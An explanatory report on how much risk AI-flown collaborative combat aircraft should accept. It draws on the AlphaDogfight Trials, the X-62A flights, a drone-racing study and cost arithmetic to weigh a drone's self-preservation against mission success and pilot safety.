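# Risk tolerance and self-preservation in autonomous combat aircraft that fly with human pilots

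## Autonomous combat aircraft and the meaning of risk tolerance

A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) is an uncrewed jet that flies missions with crewed fighters. A human gives it tasks instead of steering it, and software on board works out how to carry them out. The US Air Force has two designs in production, and Australia, Türkiye and China fly comparable jets. CCAs are appealing partly because they add sensors and weapons to a small force of expensive fighters, and partly because they do this "while taking on risk that would otherwise fall to pilots" (Military Times, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*, 2026).

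Somebody has to decide how much risk the aircraft should accept. Much of that decision is built into the software, because it chooses the aircraft's path, altitude and distance from other aircraft.

### What the pilot orders and what the software works out

In early October 2026, the pilot of an F-22 Raptor, a crewed stealth fighter, directed a YFQ-44A, the prototype of a CCA made by the American company Anduril. According to Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, the pilot sent high-level directives, which the drone's software interpreted and carried out in real time, flying manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Crewed fighters had already flown beside both American CCA designs that summer, but had not controlled them (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*).

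Stassis does not list the directives, but an earlier flight shows what such orders can look like. In February 2026 an F-22 pilot commanded an MQ-20 Avenger, another General Atomics drone. Air Force Times' *F-22 Raptor, MQ-20 drone complete manned-unmanned flight exercise* (2026) names three of the drone's tasks: flying to waypoints, holding a combat air patrol pattern and engaging simulated airborne threats.

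An order to patrol specifies an area and perhaps a time, but not how close the drone should fly to a known threat, how much fuel it should keep for the flight home or how far it should stay from the F-22. Mission autonomy is the software that makes these decisions and turns the order into manoeuvres. The flight controls, which keep the aircraft stable, are a separate layer underneath. The agent is the decision-making software that flies the aircraft, whether engineers wrote its rules by hand or a computer learned them.

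*Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* (Moscioni, 2025) quotes the division of labour intended by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A human may handle the overall strategy and choose the targets and weapon, while the autonomous system handles the details of manoeuvre and engagement tactics. Those details can greatly affect how likely the aircraft is to come back from a given order, so the software influences the level of risk even though, on paper, the human makes the weighty decisions.

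### Where the programmes stand in late 2026

The Air Force picked General Atomics and Anduril for the first phase of its programme, Increment 1, in 2024. Their prototypes first flew in August and October 2025. One of the General Atomics aircraft crashed early in 2026, which paused its tests, according to 45eNord.ca's *L'USAF commande la production du FQ-42 de General Atomics et du FQ-44* (2026). In June the Air Force still ordered both designs into production, four months ahead of schedule, as the FQ-42A and the FQ-44A. By September they had been named Vengeance and Fury, and Air Force Secretary Troy Meink had set a goal of at least 500 in service by 2032, according to Military Times' *Vengeance and Fury* (2026).

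In June, Meink spoke of more than 150 combat-capable CCAs by the end of the decade and a long-term goal of roughly 1,000. MeriTalk's *Air Force Plans to Field 1,000 Autonomous Aircraft by 2032* also gives a figure of 1,000, but that total combines 500 CCAs with 500 of a cheaper drone that is to succeed the MQ-9 Reaper. These plans depend on money that Congress had not yet approved in September. The fiscal 2027 request includes $996.5 million to start buying CCAs and about $1.37 billion for further research and development. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, puts entry into service around the end of the decade. He also reports that the number of drones per crewed fighter is still unclear, though past proposals range from three to eight, and that a senior general worries about how much information one pilot can absorb.

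The Air Force buys the software separately from the aircraft, which matters more for risk than the production totals. Military Times reported in June that six companies hold places in a six-year pool and that three of them (Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) went straight into the first of two six-month rounds of competition. The Air Force plans to name one primary supplier for Increment 1 by summer 2027. The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) makes the competition possible. It is a modular, government-owned software design that lets the government move an agent from one aircraft type to another. In February, Collins' software used A-GRA to fly the General Atomics prototype, carrying out a ground operator's commands for more than four hours.

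So a Fury with one company's agent may take more risks than the same Fury with another's. Its willingness to take risks depends on the software and its settings, and a pilot can infer little about it from the airframe. Pilots' opinions can also affect what a vendor is paid, since under the contracts it earns the full licence fee only if its product fits "warfighter needs and feedback".

Other countries are at very different stages. Australia had eight early MQ-28 Ghost Bats in testing in February 2026 and was on course to have ten operational aircraft by 2028, according to Defense News' *Australia prepares for next batch of ‘Ghost Bat’ warplane buddy drones* (2026). The Boeing-made aircraft fired its first air-to-air missile in December 2025 and carried out its first successful bomb attack on a ground target a year later, according to Australian Aviation's *Ghost Bat executes first successful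 air-to-ground bomb attack* (2026). In Türkiye, the manufacturer Baykar delivered the first three Kızılelma jets in November 2026 after 600 test and training sorties. Daily Sabah's *Türkiye becomes 1st to add unmanned fighter jet to military inventory* repeats the company's claim to a world first and reports an Indonesian order for twelve. China's air force released a video in November 2025 of its GJ-11 stealth drone in formation with a J-20 fighter, and some Chinese pilots now practise with simulated wingmen, according to UA.News' *China adds drone simulations to fighter pilot training*, which cites the South China Morning Post. Global Times' *PLA’s drone family expands as state media details GJ-11’s combat capability* relies on a commentator on state television for its statement that the GJ-11 is ready for combat. Germany has moved more slowly and dropped a plan to buy Ghost Bats quickly.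 Newdick (2026), in *Germany Drops Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat Rapid Procurement Plan*, expects the wider competition to run into the next decade. Airbus, which flew its version of the American Valkyrie drone in Europe in October, still promises a combat-ready aircraft by 2029, according to Großwald's *Airbus and Kratos Fly the U740 Valkyrie in Europe* (2026).

### Risk tolerance, self-preservation and the four things at risk

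In a television interview quoted in *Türkiye launches Kızılelma drone production with Ukrainian AI-322F engine* (Cherevko, 2025), Baykar's chairman, Selçuk Bayraktar, gave the popular view of these aircraft when he said that the Kızılelma "is unmanned, so you can easily risk them". He is right that there is no one in the cockpit to put at risk, but this doesn't settle how readily a commander should risk losing the aircraft, and it doesn't address the risk to other people nearby.

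Risk tolerance is how much chance of loss an agent accepts for a given gain in mission success. Self-preservation is the weight that an agent's design gives to the survival of its own aircraft. It can be a number or rule that engineers set, or a tendency that training produced, and the term does not imply that the agent has feelings or wishes. An agent with no self-preservation would still avoid some dangers during a mission, because an aircraft that goes down halfway cannot finish its task, but it would have no reason to bring the aircraft home once the task was complete.

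"Loss" needs an object, and in this field there are four.

The first is the aircraft itself. Air forces describe CCAs as attritable, meaning they are built to be reused but are cheap enough that a commander can accept losing one. An expendable aircraft need not come back at all. CCAs are cheap only in relative terms, since the Air Force estimates about $20 million for the air vehicle before mission equipment. Defense Daily's *USAF Discussing CCA, Increment 2 Attributes* reported that the Air Force chief of staff, General Kenneth Wilsbach, was still asking in September whether the next version should be "more attritable/expendable or more exquisite".

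Crewed teammates are the second. A drone endangers them directly if it flies too close, and indirectly if it fails to do a job their safety depends on. Moscioni, a Navy pilot, says a pilot has to trust a CCA to manoeuvre properly, keep enough separation to avoid a collision and go after the correct enemy aircraft.

The mission is also at risk, but it differs from the other items on the list because it is the reason for accepting the other risks. A drone can endanger it by getting shot down early or by hanging back until the chance has passed.

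The last group at risk is people outside the fight: those who live under the flight path, the crews and passengers of other aircraft, and civilians near a target. Rules on weapons protect some of them, but a jet can hurt people without firing anything. A Kızılelma, which can weigh 8.5 tonnes at take-off, could hit people on the ground if it failed in flight.

One simple way to put the four together is to measure everything in units of one successful mission. Suppose an agent compares a riskier way of flying with a safer one. It takes the riskier way when the following sum is positive:

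gain = Δs − (w₁ × Δa) − (w₂ × Δc) − (w₃ × Δp)

Here Δs is the increase in the chance of mission success. Δa, Δc and Δp are the increases in the chance of losing the aircraft, of losing a crewed teammate and of harming someone outside the fight. The three weights express how bad each loss is relative to failing the mission, and w₁ is the agent's self-preservation. A smaller weight means the agent has a greater risk tolerance for that kind of loss. The sum gives "bold" an exact meaning, though real software need not contain such a formula, and some software handles the gravest losses with fixed limits instead of weights.

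In an invented example, a pilot tells a CCA to identify an aircraft some distance ahead. If the drone stays well back, it has a 60 percent chance of succeeding and a 2 percent chance of being lost. If it moves closer, those chances rise to 80 and 12 percent. With w₁ at 0.5, the gain in success outweighs the added danger (0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15), so the drone moves closer. A short cut near the pilot's F-22 would add one percentage point to the chance of success, but also 0.1 points to the chance of a collision that kills the pilot. With w₂ at 100, the result is negative (0.01 − 0.10 = −0.09), so the drone takes the longer route. It is consistent for the drone to accept a 10-point increase in the risk to itself and refuse a 0.1-point increase in the risk to the pilot, so calling it "aggressive" or "cautious" is incomplete without specifying which risk is meant.

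### Too aggressive and too cautious

An agent is too aggressive when it takes a risk that its commander, knowing the same facts, would have refused for the same gain, and too cautious when it refuses a risk the commander would have accepted. The risk a commander would accept depends on how much the mission matters, so the same flying can be right on a very important mission and wrong on a routine patrol.

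If the commander in the example would also set w₁ at 0.5, an agent with a weight of 3 is too cautious, because it stays back and gives up 20 points of success to avoid 10 points of danger. An agent with a weight of 0.05 is not cautious enough. It would accept up to 20 extra points of danger to its aircraft for one more point of success, and over a campaign it would lose drones for little added success.

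Excess aggression destroys aircraft and can kill people when it puts teammates or bystanders at risk. A pilot who has seen it once will watch the drone closely, override it (replace what it was about to do with a human command) or send it elsewhere, which leaves less attention for the pilot's own flying. Excess caution can also endanger the pilot, because if the drone avoids a task that still has to be done, the crewed fighter does it and takes the risk that the CCA was bought to take. Excess caution is harder to notice because a drone that turns away too soon comes home intact, so there is no wreck or inquiry, and people can only argue about what might have happened.

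Adjusting the weight reduces one error but increases the other. Better sensing and prediction can reduce both, because an agent can also err when its weights are right but its estimates are wrong. A drone that estimates the danger at 2 percent when it is really 12 percent will look reckless to the pilot flying beside it, even though its designers chose its risk tolerance carefully. A poorly chosen weight and a bad estimate look alike to the pilot, but they need different fixes.

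### Where an agent's risk tolerance comes from

An engineer can set a weight or a limit directly in hand-written software, but this is less straightforward in a trained agent. The agent flies the aircraft using a policy, a rule that maps what it observes (its speed and height, the positions of other aircraft, the order it has received) to its next action many times a second. The policy is usually a large neural network, and the agent learns it through practice in a simulator rather than from rules an engineer writes.

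Reinforcement learning trains an agent by scoring its simulated flights. A formula called a reward function assigns the points, for instance one point for completing the task and minus half a point for losing the aircraft. The agent's network begins by acting more or less at random. After each batch of flights, the training program changes the network slightly so that the actions that led to higher scores become more likely. In self-play, a common variant, the opponent is another copy or an earlier version of the same agent, so it improves too. The most advanced entrants in DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest in simulated air combat, learned this way without human input, as Moscioni recounts, and the simulation ran faster than real time. An agent can crash many times in simulation, without destroying a real aircraft, before it controls a real jet.

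In the example, the half-point penalty for a lost aircraft is equivalent to setting w₁ to 0.5. Training pushes the policy towards accepting up to two points of danger for each point of success, whether or not anyone on the project discussed that trade-off. The result is approximate, because a network learns from the situations it has met and may behave differently in new ones. The trained policy also has no separate risk setting that an engineer could read or adjust. The formula scores only what the simulator represents. If the simulated world has no villages under the flight path and no airliners passing through, training gives no weight to people outside the fight, and any protection for them has to come from another part of the system.

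## How pilots have judged AI-flown fighters

Nobody can read an agent's risk tolerance directly from its trained policy, so pilots have had to judge these agents by fighting them or watching them fly. The best-known opportunity to do so was the AlphaDogfight Trials, which DARPA ran in 2019 and 2020. DARPA cared about pilots' opinions as well as the score. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the programme manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, describes the goal as earning "the respect of a fighter pilot" and eventually of fighter pilots in general.

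### The AlphaDogfight Trials

*AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the arena that the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built for the contest, in which two simulated fighters fought at close range. APL also wrote agents for the eight competing teams to train against. The simplest, "Zombie", flew straight and level at a fixed speed, while the most advanced had learned by self-play. At the first two events, in November 2019 and January 2020, the teams' agents fought only APL's agents. At the finals in August 2020, they also fought each other, and the champion then fought a human pilot.

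Heron Systems, a company of 30 people, built the champion, which beat Lockheed Martin's agent in the final round, according to The War Zone's *AI Claims “Flawless Victory” Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight* (2020). Aviation Week's *DARPA* reports that Heron's agent, Falco, trained for about five weeks by fighting billions of simulated dogfights against a league of 102 other agents with different reward functions and different ways of controlling the aircraft.

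Falco turned towards its opponent as soon as a fight began, flew straight at it while firing, and veered off at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. The Center for Public Integrity reported that Falco had 213 kills and 16 losses against the other computer pilots.

The human pilot, known only by his call sign, "Banger", had graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course and had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16. He had watched the earlier rounds and tried to evade Falco's opening attack, but he lost all five fights in about ten minutes without scoring a hit.

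In the fifth fight, Banger took the combat down towards the hard deck, a minimum altitude that counts as the ground. This was a sensible tactic because in earlier trials Heron's agents "were hard-decking almost 50% of the time in defensive situations", lead developer Ben Bell told Aviation Week. Heron had aimed for zero hard-deck crashes in the finals, and Falco stayed above the hard deck.

Air Force training rules would have forbidden much of what the audience saw. In training, pilots may not pass within 500 feet of each other or fire the gun at an angle of more than 135 degrees, measured from the target's tail, so that 180 degrees is head-on. The simulator did not enforce either limit, and Javorsek said both aircraft "were violating routinely".

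Banger thought the rules had still affected him, because following them in training builds habits. He said he might not be comfortable putting his aircraft where it could hit something, or taking a shot from nearly head-on, and that the agent exploited this. His account does not quite fit with Javorsek's, since Banger's aircraft was also breaking the limits, but both can be true. A pilot can end up inside 500 feet because his opponent flew at him.

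He nevertheless wanted such an agent on his own side. If he had an autonomous system in combat against a single adversary, he said, "I would love to have it take that high-aspect gunshot on the enemy". This suggests he would set a lower self-preservation weight for an uncrewed wingman than for an aircraft carrying him. He was talking about real combat and about danger to the drone, so his remark does not show that he would accept a drone passing within 100 feet of its own pilot's jet.

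### Did Falco win by ignoring its own survival?

On 10 September 2020, three weeks after the match, Mark Lewis told the Defense News Conference that the agent had done so well because "it wasn't so concerned about self-preservation" and would do things that a human pilot wouldn't. Lewis was the Pentagon's director of research and engineering for modernization, and his office oversaw DARPA. Defense News (2020) published the remark the same day. Seapower also reported it and added that the simulation was not a completely realistic version of air combat. The Center for Public Integrity had already written in August that self-preservation instincts did not constrain the system.

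Bell, who built the agent, described it differently in Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*, saying that Falco gave equal emphasis to damaging its opponent and minimising its own risk. It would take a 51 percent chance of a kill as the two aircraft approached each other on equal terms.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much self-preservation that implies. Suppose that a head-on pass always destroys exactly one of the two aircraft and that declining the pass costs nothing. Let p be the agent's chance of winning and w₁ its self-preservation, measured in successful missions. Then:

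gain = p − w₁ × (1 − p)

The agent should attack when p is greater than w₁ ÷ (1 + w₁). If it weighs its own loss and its opponent's equally, w₁ is 1 and the threshold is 50 percent, which fits Bell's figure. A commander who valued the aircraft half as much as a successful mission would attack above 33 percent, so by that standard Falco was slightly cautious. A pilot who considered his own death as bad as 19 failed missions would want a 95 percent chance of success before attacking. An agent with no self-preservation would attack at any odds.

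By Bell's account, then, Falco had some self-preservation, though much less than a person has. Lewis was right about the comparison with a human pilot, but he left out how well Falco could aim, which made a head-on pass a better choice for Falco than for anyone with a less steady aim. Justin Mock, a commentator at the event, credited it with "superhuman aiming ability" in Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020). Bell attributed this to smooth control. Falco issued about ten commands a second, while many rivals seemed to issue fifty, and it had to work out its path three seconds ahead to stay on target. When two agents flew at each other, both took damage, but Falco tended to win because it kept its nose on the opponent for longer.

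The simulation also made the risk more worthwhile than it would be in a real aircraft. Instead of a gun, each aircraft had a cone 3,000 feet long and one degree wide that damaged any target it touched. Falco did not have to decide when to fire, and Bell admitted that training an agent to pull the trigger would have been difficult because the data are so sparse. A real gun also runs out of ammunition, and its shells take time to reach the target.

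Falco also had perfect information about both aircraft. APL tried to compensate by giving Banger a headset display, designed with help from current and former pilots, that was meant to match what the agent received. But Banger had to read and interpret the display, while Falco received the numbers directly. Bell acknowledged that this setup put the human at a disadvantage.

Banger probably benefited from feeling no g-forces. In the last fight he pulled several 9g turns that would have been very hard on his body in a real jet. He could also change his approach between fights, whereas the organisers did not allow the agents to learn during the event.

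Lewis's remark is therefore plausibly part of the explanation, but the match can't show how large a part. A fairer test would give the same agent a higher weight on its own safety and match it against the same pilot. Bell told Sandboxx News that Heron could adjust the agent in this way, which might make pilots more comfortable with it.

### The X-62A against a crewed F-16

DARPA next put agents in a real jet, the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified F-16 that belongs to the Air Force Test Pilot School in California. Agents first flew it in December 2022 against simulated adversaries. DARPA (2023) reported no major issues, though the aircraft behaved somewhat differently from the simulation. In September 2023 the X-62A spent two weeks fighting an F-16 flown by a human pilot.

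The agents that had beaten people in simulation were not ready for live flight. They had not yet been trained to follow combat training rules or the limits that keep a pilot from breaking the jet, Defense News (2024) reported. Engineers added the structural limits before the live flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Colonel James Valpiani, commandant of the U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School, said the team moved to live flight only after an agent was routinely safe in simulation.

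The team was cautious in the air too. It began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to attacks and finally to nose-to-nose passes, according to Lieutenant Colonel Maryann Karlen of the school in The Washington Times (2024). The two jets flew at up to 1,200 miles per hour and came within 2,000 feet of each other, which is four times the training minimum and twenty times the distance of Falco's closest passes. The wider margin could come from what the agents had learned or from how the team arranged the fights.

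Two safety pilots sat in the X-62A, monitored its systems and switched between AI agents. They could disengage the software at any time, but Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that they never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. In May 2024, then Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A while agents responded to a simulated threat. FlightGlobal reports that neither he nor his safety pilot touched the controls.

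This is good evidence that the agents did nothing the safety pilots considered an immediate danger. It is weaker evidence that the pilots liked the flying. A test pilot who knows the plan for a sortie may sit through a manoeuvre that would make a squadron pilot take control, and a record of takeovers omits any concern that didn't lead to one. DARPA measured pilots' trust separately, in flights designed for the purpose.

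DARPA and the Air Force also withheld the results of the agents' September 2023 fights. Fortune (2024) reported the following May that some versions of the agents were already beating human pilots. By then there had been only about two dozen such flights, although the Air Force Research Laboratory said the X-62A's safety system let engineers update an agent and fly it again within hours.

As in the simulator, the X-62A's agents received the adversary's position and motion as data and did not have to work them out from sensors (Search, 2025, *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*). Search, an Air Force test pilot, points out that real sensors can give false warnings, lose a target or measure its range ambiguously. A pass at 2,000 feet that is safe with exact data is riskier with a poor estimate of the adversary's position.

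In May and June 2025, Saab and the German company Helsing tested Helsing's Centaur agent in simulated combat beyond visual range. The agent flew a Gripen E fighter with a pilot aboard, manoeuvring the aircraft and cueing the pilot to fire. A rule about passing within 500 feet seldom matters at that range. The pilot has to judge whether the agent goes too far towards a threat or turns back too soon, and both mistakes are harder to see than a near-collision.

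### A racing pilot who took more risks when he was behind

Pilots judge an agent's boldness against their own, but a person's willingness to take risks can change within minutes. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this from races between small AI-flown drones and Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. Each race was three laps of an indoor course with seven gates. The agents had trained in simulation against earlier versions of themselves and a mix of other agents.

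When each flew the course alone, Schaepper and the agent finished every run. In five one-on-one races, the agent finished every time, while Schaepper completed an average of 53 percent of the distance before crashing. In four races against three agents at once, he averaged 58 percent of the distance and the agents averaged 92 percent. He was usually behind, and the researchers saw him try increasingly aggressive manoeuvres to catch up. In many of these he hit a gate or lost control. Schaepper agreed that falling behind early often forces a human pilot onto riskier lines. The agents kept steady safety margins whether leading or trailing.

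The comparison involves one pilot and nine races, and he rarely led, so it can't show how he would have flown in front. He also saw the race only through a camera on his drone, while motion-capture cameras gave each agent the position and speed of every competitor, so some of his crashes may have happened because he couldn't see enough. His own account makes the researchers' interpretation more convincing than the numbers alone would.

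A 220-gram drone is very different from a fighter. Search argues that conclusions drawn from drone simulations would probably not hold for high-performance aircraft, because the two differ in speed and manoeuvrability. Geles and colleagues also did their work for civilian and sporting purposes. But the possibility of training a policy whose margins stay steady under competitive pressure does carry over to fighters.

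Geles and colleagues regard this steadiness as essential where machines operate near people, and a pilot would find it easier to fly beside a drone with predictable margins. But taking more risk when behind is sometimes reasonable, because a racer in last place loses little by crashing if only first place counts. A policy with fixed margins also can't take more risk for a more important mission unless its designers build in a way to instruct it to.

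### Three meanings of "too aggressive"

DARPA staff and Air Force pilots widely described Falco as aggressive, according to Sandboxx News. When pilots call an agent too aggressive, they may mean that its behavior is against a rule, actually dangerous, or unfamiliar to them. A head-on gun attack can be all three, but the complaints are worth separating because each needs different evidence and a different remedy.

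Rule-breaking is the easiest fault to establish. Anyone with a recording of the flight can check whether the aircraft came within 500 feet of another aircraft or fired from more than 135 degrees. Developers can fix it by teaching the agent the rule or enforcing the rule with other software. Aviation Week notes that these limits would not apply in real combat, so an attack that breaks the rules in an exercise could be acceptable in a war. An agent still has to be able to obey them to train safely with the pilots it is meant to support.

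An agent's flying is dangerous if it causes too many losses for what it gains, whether or not a rule forbids it. Valpiani told reporters that there had been dozens of mid-air collisions among F-16s and F/A-18s over the past few decades, and the 500-foot rule is meant to prevent more. The rule also has a combat purpose, according to the Center for Public Integrity, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage and lose an engine. In a simulated fight that ends with the kill, wreckage would never damage the agent's aircraft, so Falco's 213 kills and 16 losses can't show whether its attacks would be worth the risk in a real F-16.

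Dangerous flying can also come from a lack of skill or information. Heron's early agents flew into the hard deck even though they gained nothing by it. In the drone-racing study, some agents had trained alone and could not observe other drones. When four copies of such an agent raced each other, they all took the same line and had an 85 percent chance of a collision at the first gate, which would have looked reckless to a spectator.

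The remaining behaviour is merely unfamiliar to pilots. The Georgia Tech Research Institute, whose own agent came sixth in the AlphaDogfight Trials, interviewed fighter pilots while building it. GTRI (2020) reports that they stressed getting behind an opponent and staying there, whereas Falco won by facing its opponents, which pilots don't typically do. Bell thought that something can be scary to a human pilot and still be effective. If he is right about a particular manoeuvre, the agent doesn't need to change, but the pilots need to see the manoeuvre and have it explained.

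When a wingman flies in an unfamiliar way, the pilot can't predict what it will do and has to keep watching it, even if it is flying safely. Schaepper found that tightly packed agents increased his mental workload and made it hard to plan an overtaking move. General Mark Kelly, a former head of Air Combat Command, warned that fighter pilots would resist CCAs unless they were completely satisfied that the aircraft were trustworthy and safe to fly with. Their resistance would be a practical problem even if the loss figures showed they were wrong.

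### Evidence of too much caution

There are few published complaints that an AI-flown fighter was too cautious. Of the competitors in the AlphaDogfight Trials, the human pilot, Banger, gave the clearest account of holding back, which he blamed on his training.

How these agents were tested partly explains the shortage. An agent that avoids combat is unlikely to win a dogfighting tournament, so timid agents are eliminated before a pilot faces them. The X-62A team instead put safety first, but it kept the scores secret, so outsiders can't tell whether wide safety margins made the agents lose any fights. Neither programme gave an agent a long mission in which it could turn for home too early.

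Geles and colleagues measured what drones can lose by flying cautiously in 64,000 simulated races with four drones in each. The agents trained alone had the fastest average lap, 4.93 seconds, and the largest share of first places, but they crashed before the end of most races. The agents trained against a varied league averaged 4.96 seconds and finished far more often. The researchers concede that where only winning matters, the faster agents' extra victories may outweigh their crashes, which would make the safer agents too cautious for that contest.

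## How much an aircraft's survival is worth in a mission

Whether a few more wins justify a few more crashes depends on what a win is worth and what a crash costs. A commander who can put both in the same units can compare a bolder way of flying with a more cautious one. The bolder way is the better choice when:

(extra chance of success) × (value of success) > (extra chance of loss) × (value of the aircraft)

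The sum here is the one from the introduction, with only the drone at risk. The self-preservation weight, w₁, is the value of the aircraft divided by the value of success. An agent that regularly prefers one option to the other behaves as if it held particular values, and testers can try to infer those values from its choices.

### The same mission with two different drones

The numbers in this example are invented. A CCA has a task that will help protect a crewed fighter. If it flies boldly, it has a 60 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of being lost. If it flies cautiously, it has a 45 percent chance of success and a 10 percent chance of being lost. The commander values the fighter and its pilot at 200 units. Success cuts the chance of losing them by 10 percentage points, so it is worth 0.10 × 200 = 20 units.

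Flying boldly raises the chance of mission success by 15 percentage points and the chance of losing the drone by 20. If success is worth 20, the expected gain is 0.15 × 20 = 3.0. If the drone is worth 25, the expected loss is 0.20 × 25 = 5.0, so it should fly cautiously. If the drone is worth 10, the expected loss is 2.0, so it should fly boldly. The two choices are equally good when the drone is worth 15.

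The value of 20 already includes protecting the fighter, so a separate term for that would count it twice. The rule would need the introduction's second weight, w₂, only if bold flying also endangered the fighter.

In the example, bold flying raises the drone's risk by 20 percentage points and lowers the fighter's by 1.5 points (15 percent of 10). That trade makes sense only if the drone is worth less than 7.5 percent of the combined value of the fighter and pilot.

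### What CCAs and fighters cost

Former Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall first estimated about $30 million per aircraft (DefenseScoop, *Air Force wants to procure first CCA drones in 2027*, 2026). He wanted to keep a CCA to a third of the price of an F-35 fighter. In March 2026 Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter programmes, said the service was "doing much better than that" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Air Force Officials Say They’re Beating Cost Goal for CCA Drones*). The $20 million estimate mentioned earlier leaves out mission equipment. Outsiders can't easily work out the full price from the budget, because the aircraft purchase funds also cover initial spare parts (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027*).

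An F-35 with its engine costs an average of about $82.5 million, according to TWZ's *CCA Loyal Wingmen Drones To Cost Quarter To Third Of An F-35*. The Valkyrie, made by the American company Kratos, is one of the cheaper drones on the market and costs $6 million to $8 million without certain mission systems (Trevithick, 2026, *MQ-58 Valkyrie Drones Now Cost $6M-$8M Each*).

A $20 million CCA therefore costs about 24 percent as much as an F-35, and a Valkyrie 7 to 10 percent as much. The threshold in the example was 7.5 percent, so on price alone only the cheapest Valkyrie should fly boldly. The $20 million drone should do so only if the commander values the fighter and pilot at about $267 million, more than three times the price of the jet, or if success cuts the risk to the fighter by 32 percentage points instead of 10.

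A value of $267 million is not absurd, because the price of an F-35 doesn't include the pilot's life and the Air Force would struggle to replace the jet during a war. The Air Force gave up its reserves for combat losses during 30 years of cuts, according to *The Need for Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Disruptive Air Warfare* (Gunzinger, Stutzriem and Sweetman, 2024). But the arithmetic shows that a low price alone can't make a drone attritable.

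### Why an aircraft's value is not its price

An aircraft that cannot be replaced quickly can be worth more than its price, as the American air campaign against Iran shows. The Air Force lost 24 MQ-9 Reapers, which are remotely piloted drones, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force dubs MQ-9 the MVP of Epic Fury* (2026). A Reaper with a full set of sensors can cost up to $50 million. The losses left the fleet at about 135, some 54 below the Air Force's own minimum. The manufacturer had closed the production line in 2025 and had fewer than ten aircraft left to sell, so the Air Force could not quickly replace further losses, whatever it spent.

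These losses don't prove that the Air Force risked its Reapers too readily. General Wilsbach, the chief of staff, told Congress that the MQ-9 was perhaps the campaign's "most valuable player" and that its strikes had consistently reduced the risk to pilots. That reduction in risk could have justified losing 24 drones under the rule above.

A fuller estimate of a drone's worth adds three amounts: the cost of replacing it, the value of the work it would have done before the replacement arrived, and the expected loss from its capture. Suppose the drone that was worth 10 in the example would cost 10 to replace and could do work worth 4 before a new one arrived. If it went down, the enemy would have a 20 percent chance of recovering something useful, which would be a loss of 30 to the commander, so the expected loss from capture is 6. The drone is now worth 20, which is above the break-even value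 of 15, so it should fly cautiously.

The harm from capture depends on where the aircraft comes down, since an enemy learns less from a wreck in deep water than from one on its own land. Because one agent may fly several types of aircraft, an enemy who recovered one drone's software might also be able to predict the behavior of many others.

The value of a drone's future missions can rise or fall during a campaign. Each surviving drone matters more when few are left, but it also has less work left to do as the campaign nears its end. Its value also depends on whether it can fly again. Mitchell Institute's *Logistics While Under Attack* (2025) argues that buying large numbers of CCAs will not be enough without the people, fuel, munitions and equipment to keep them flying. There is less reason to bring a drone back to a base with no fuel, because it can do little the next day.

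### Too little self-preservation and too much

Suppose a third way of flying raised the chance of success from 60 to 61 percent and the chance of loss from 30 to 80 percent. An agent with zero self-preservation would choose it. Over 100 missions, the commander would gain one more success, worth 20, and lose 50 more drones, worth 500 even at the lower value of 10 each.

Even the ordinary bold option uses up a fleet quickly. The table applies the chances from the example to 100 drones that each fly one mission a day, with no replacements.

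| After | Successes, bold | Successes, cautious | Drones left, bold | Drones left, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 60 | 45 | 70 | 90 |
| 2 days | 102 | 86 | 49 | 81 |
| 4 days | 152 | 155 | 24 | 66 |
| 10 days | 194 | 293 | 3 | 35 |

The bold fleet is ahead for three days, and the cautious fleet overtakes it on the fourth. A bold drone achieves an average of two successes before it is lost, and a cautious one achieves 4.5. Bold flying is therefore the better choice if the first two days will decide the war, but a poor one for a long campaign with no new drones. An agent that considers one mission at a time can't account for this difference unless the value it gives to the aircraft includes the aircraft's future use.

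A drone that protects itself too much shifts danger to the crewed fighter. The fighter is 1.5 percentage points more likely to be lost on a mission when the drone flies cautiously than when it flies boldly. Over 1,000 missions, caution would save 200 drones but lose 15 more crewed fighters. If a drone is worth 10 units and a crewed fighter 200, the commander would give up 3,000 units to save 2,000.

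### When the average hides a disaster

The rule uses averages, so it counts four drone losses on one day the same as one loss on each of four days. A commander may weigh them differently, because a pilot who loses all four drones at once has to continue alone or turn back.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures the danger of rare catastrophes by averaging the results of a given share of the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) use it in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* because an agent that only has to keep its average cost below a limit can still cause such catastrophes.

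Suppose engineers are choosing between two policies. Policy A loses four aircraft in 10 percent of missions and none in the rest, an average of 0.4 aircraft per mission. Policy B loses one aircraft in half of its missions and none in the rest, an average of 0.5. Engineers who want to minimise average losses would choose A.

Now take only the worst fifth of missions. For A, half of these are the missions that lose four aircraft. The other half lose none, because A has no other bad missions with which to fill the fifth. The CVaR is:

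(0.10 × 4 + 0.10 × 0) ÷ 0.20 = 2.0

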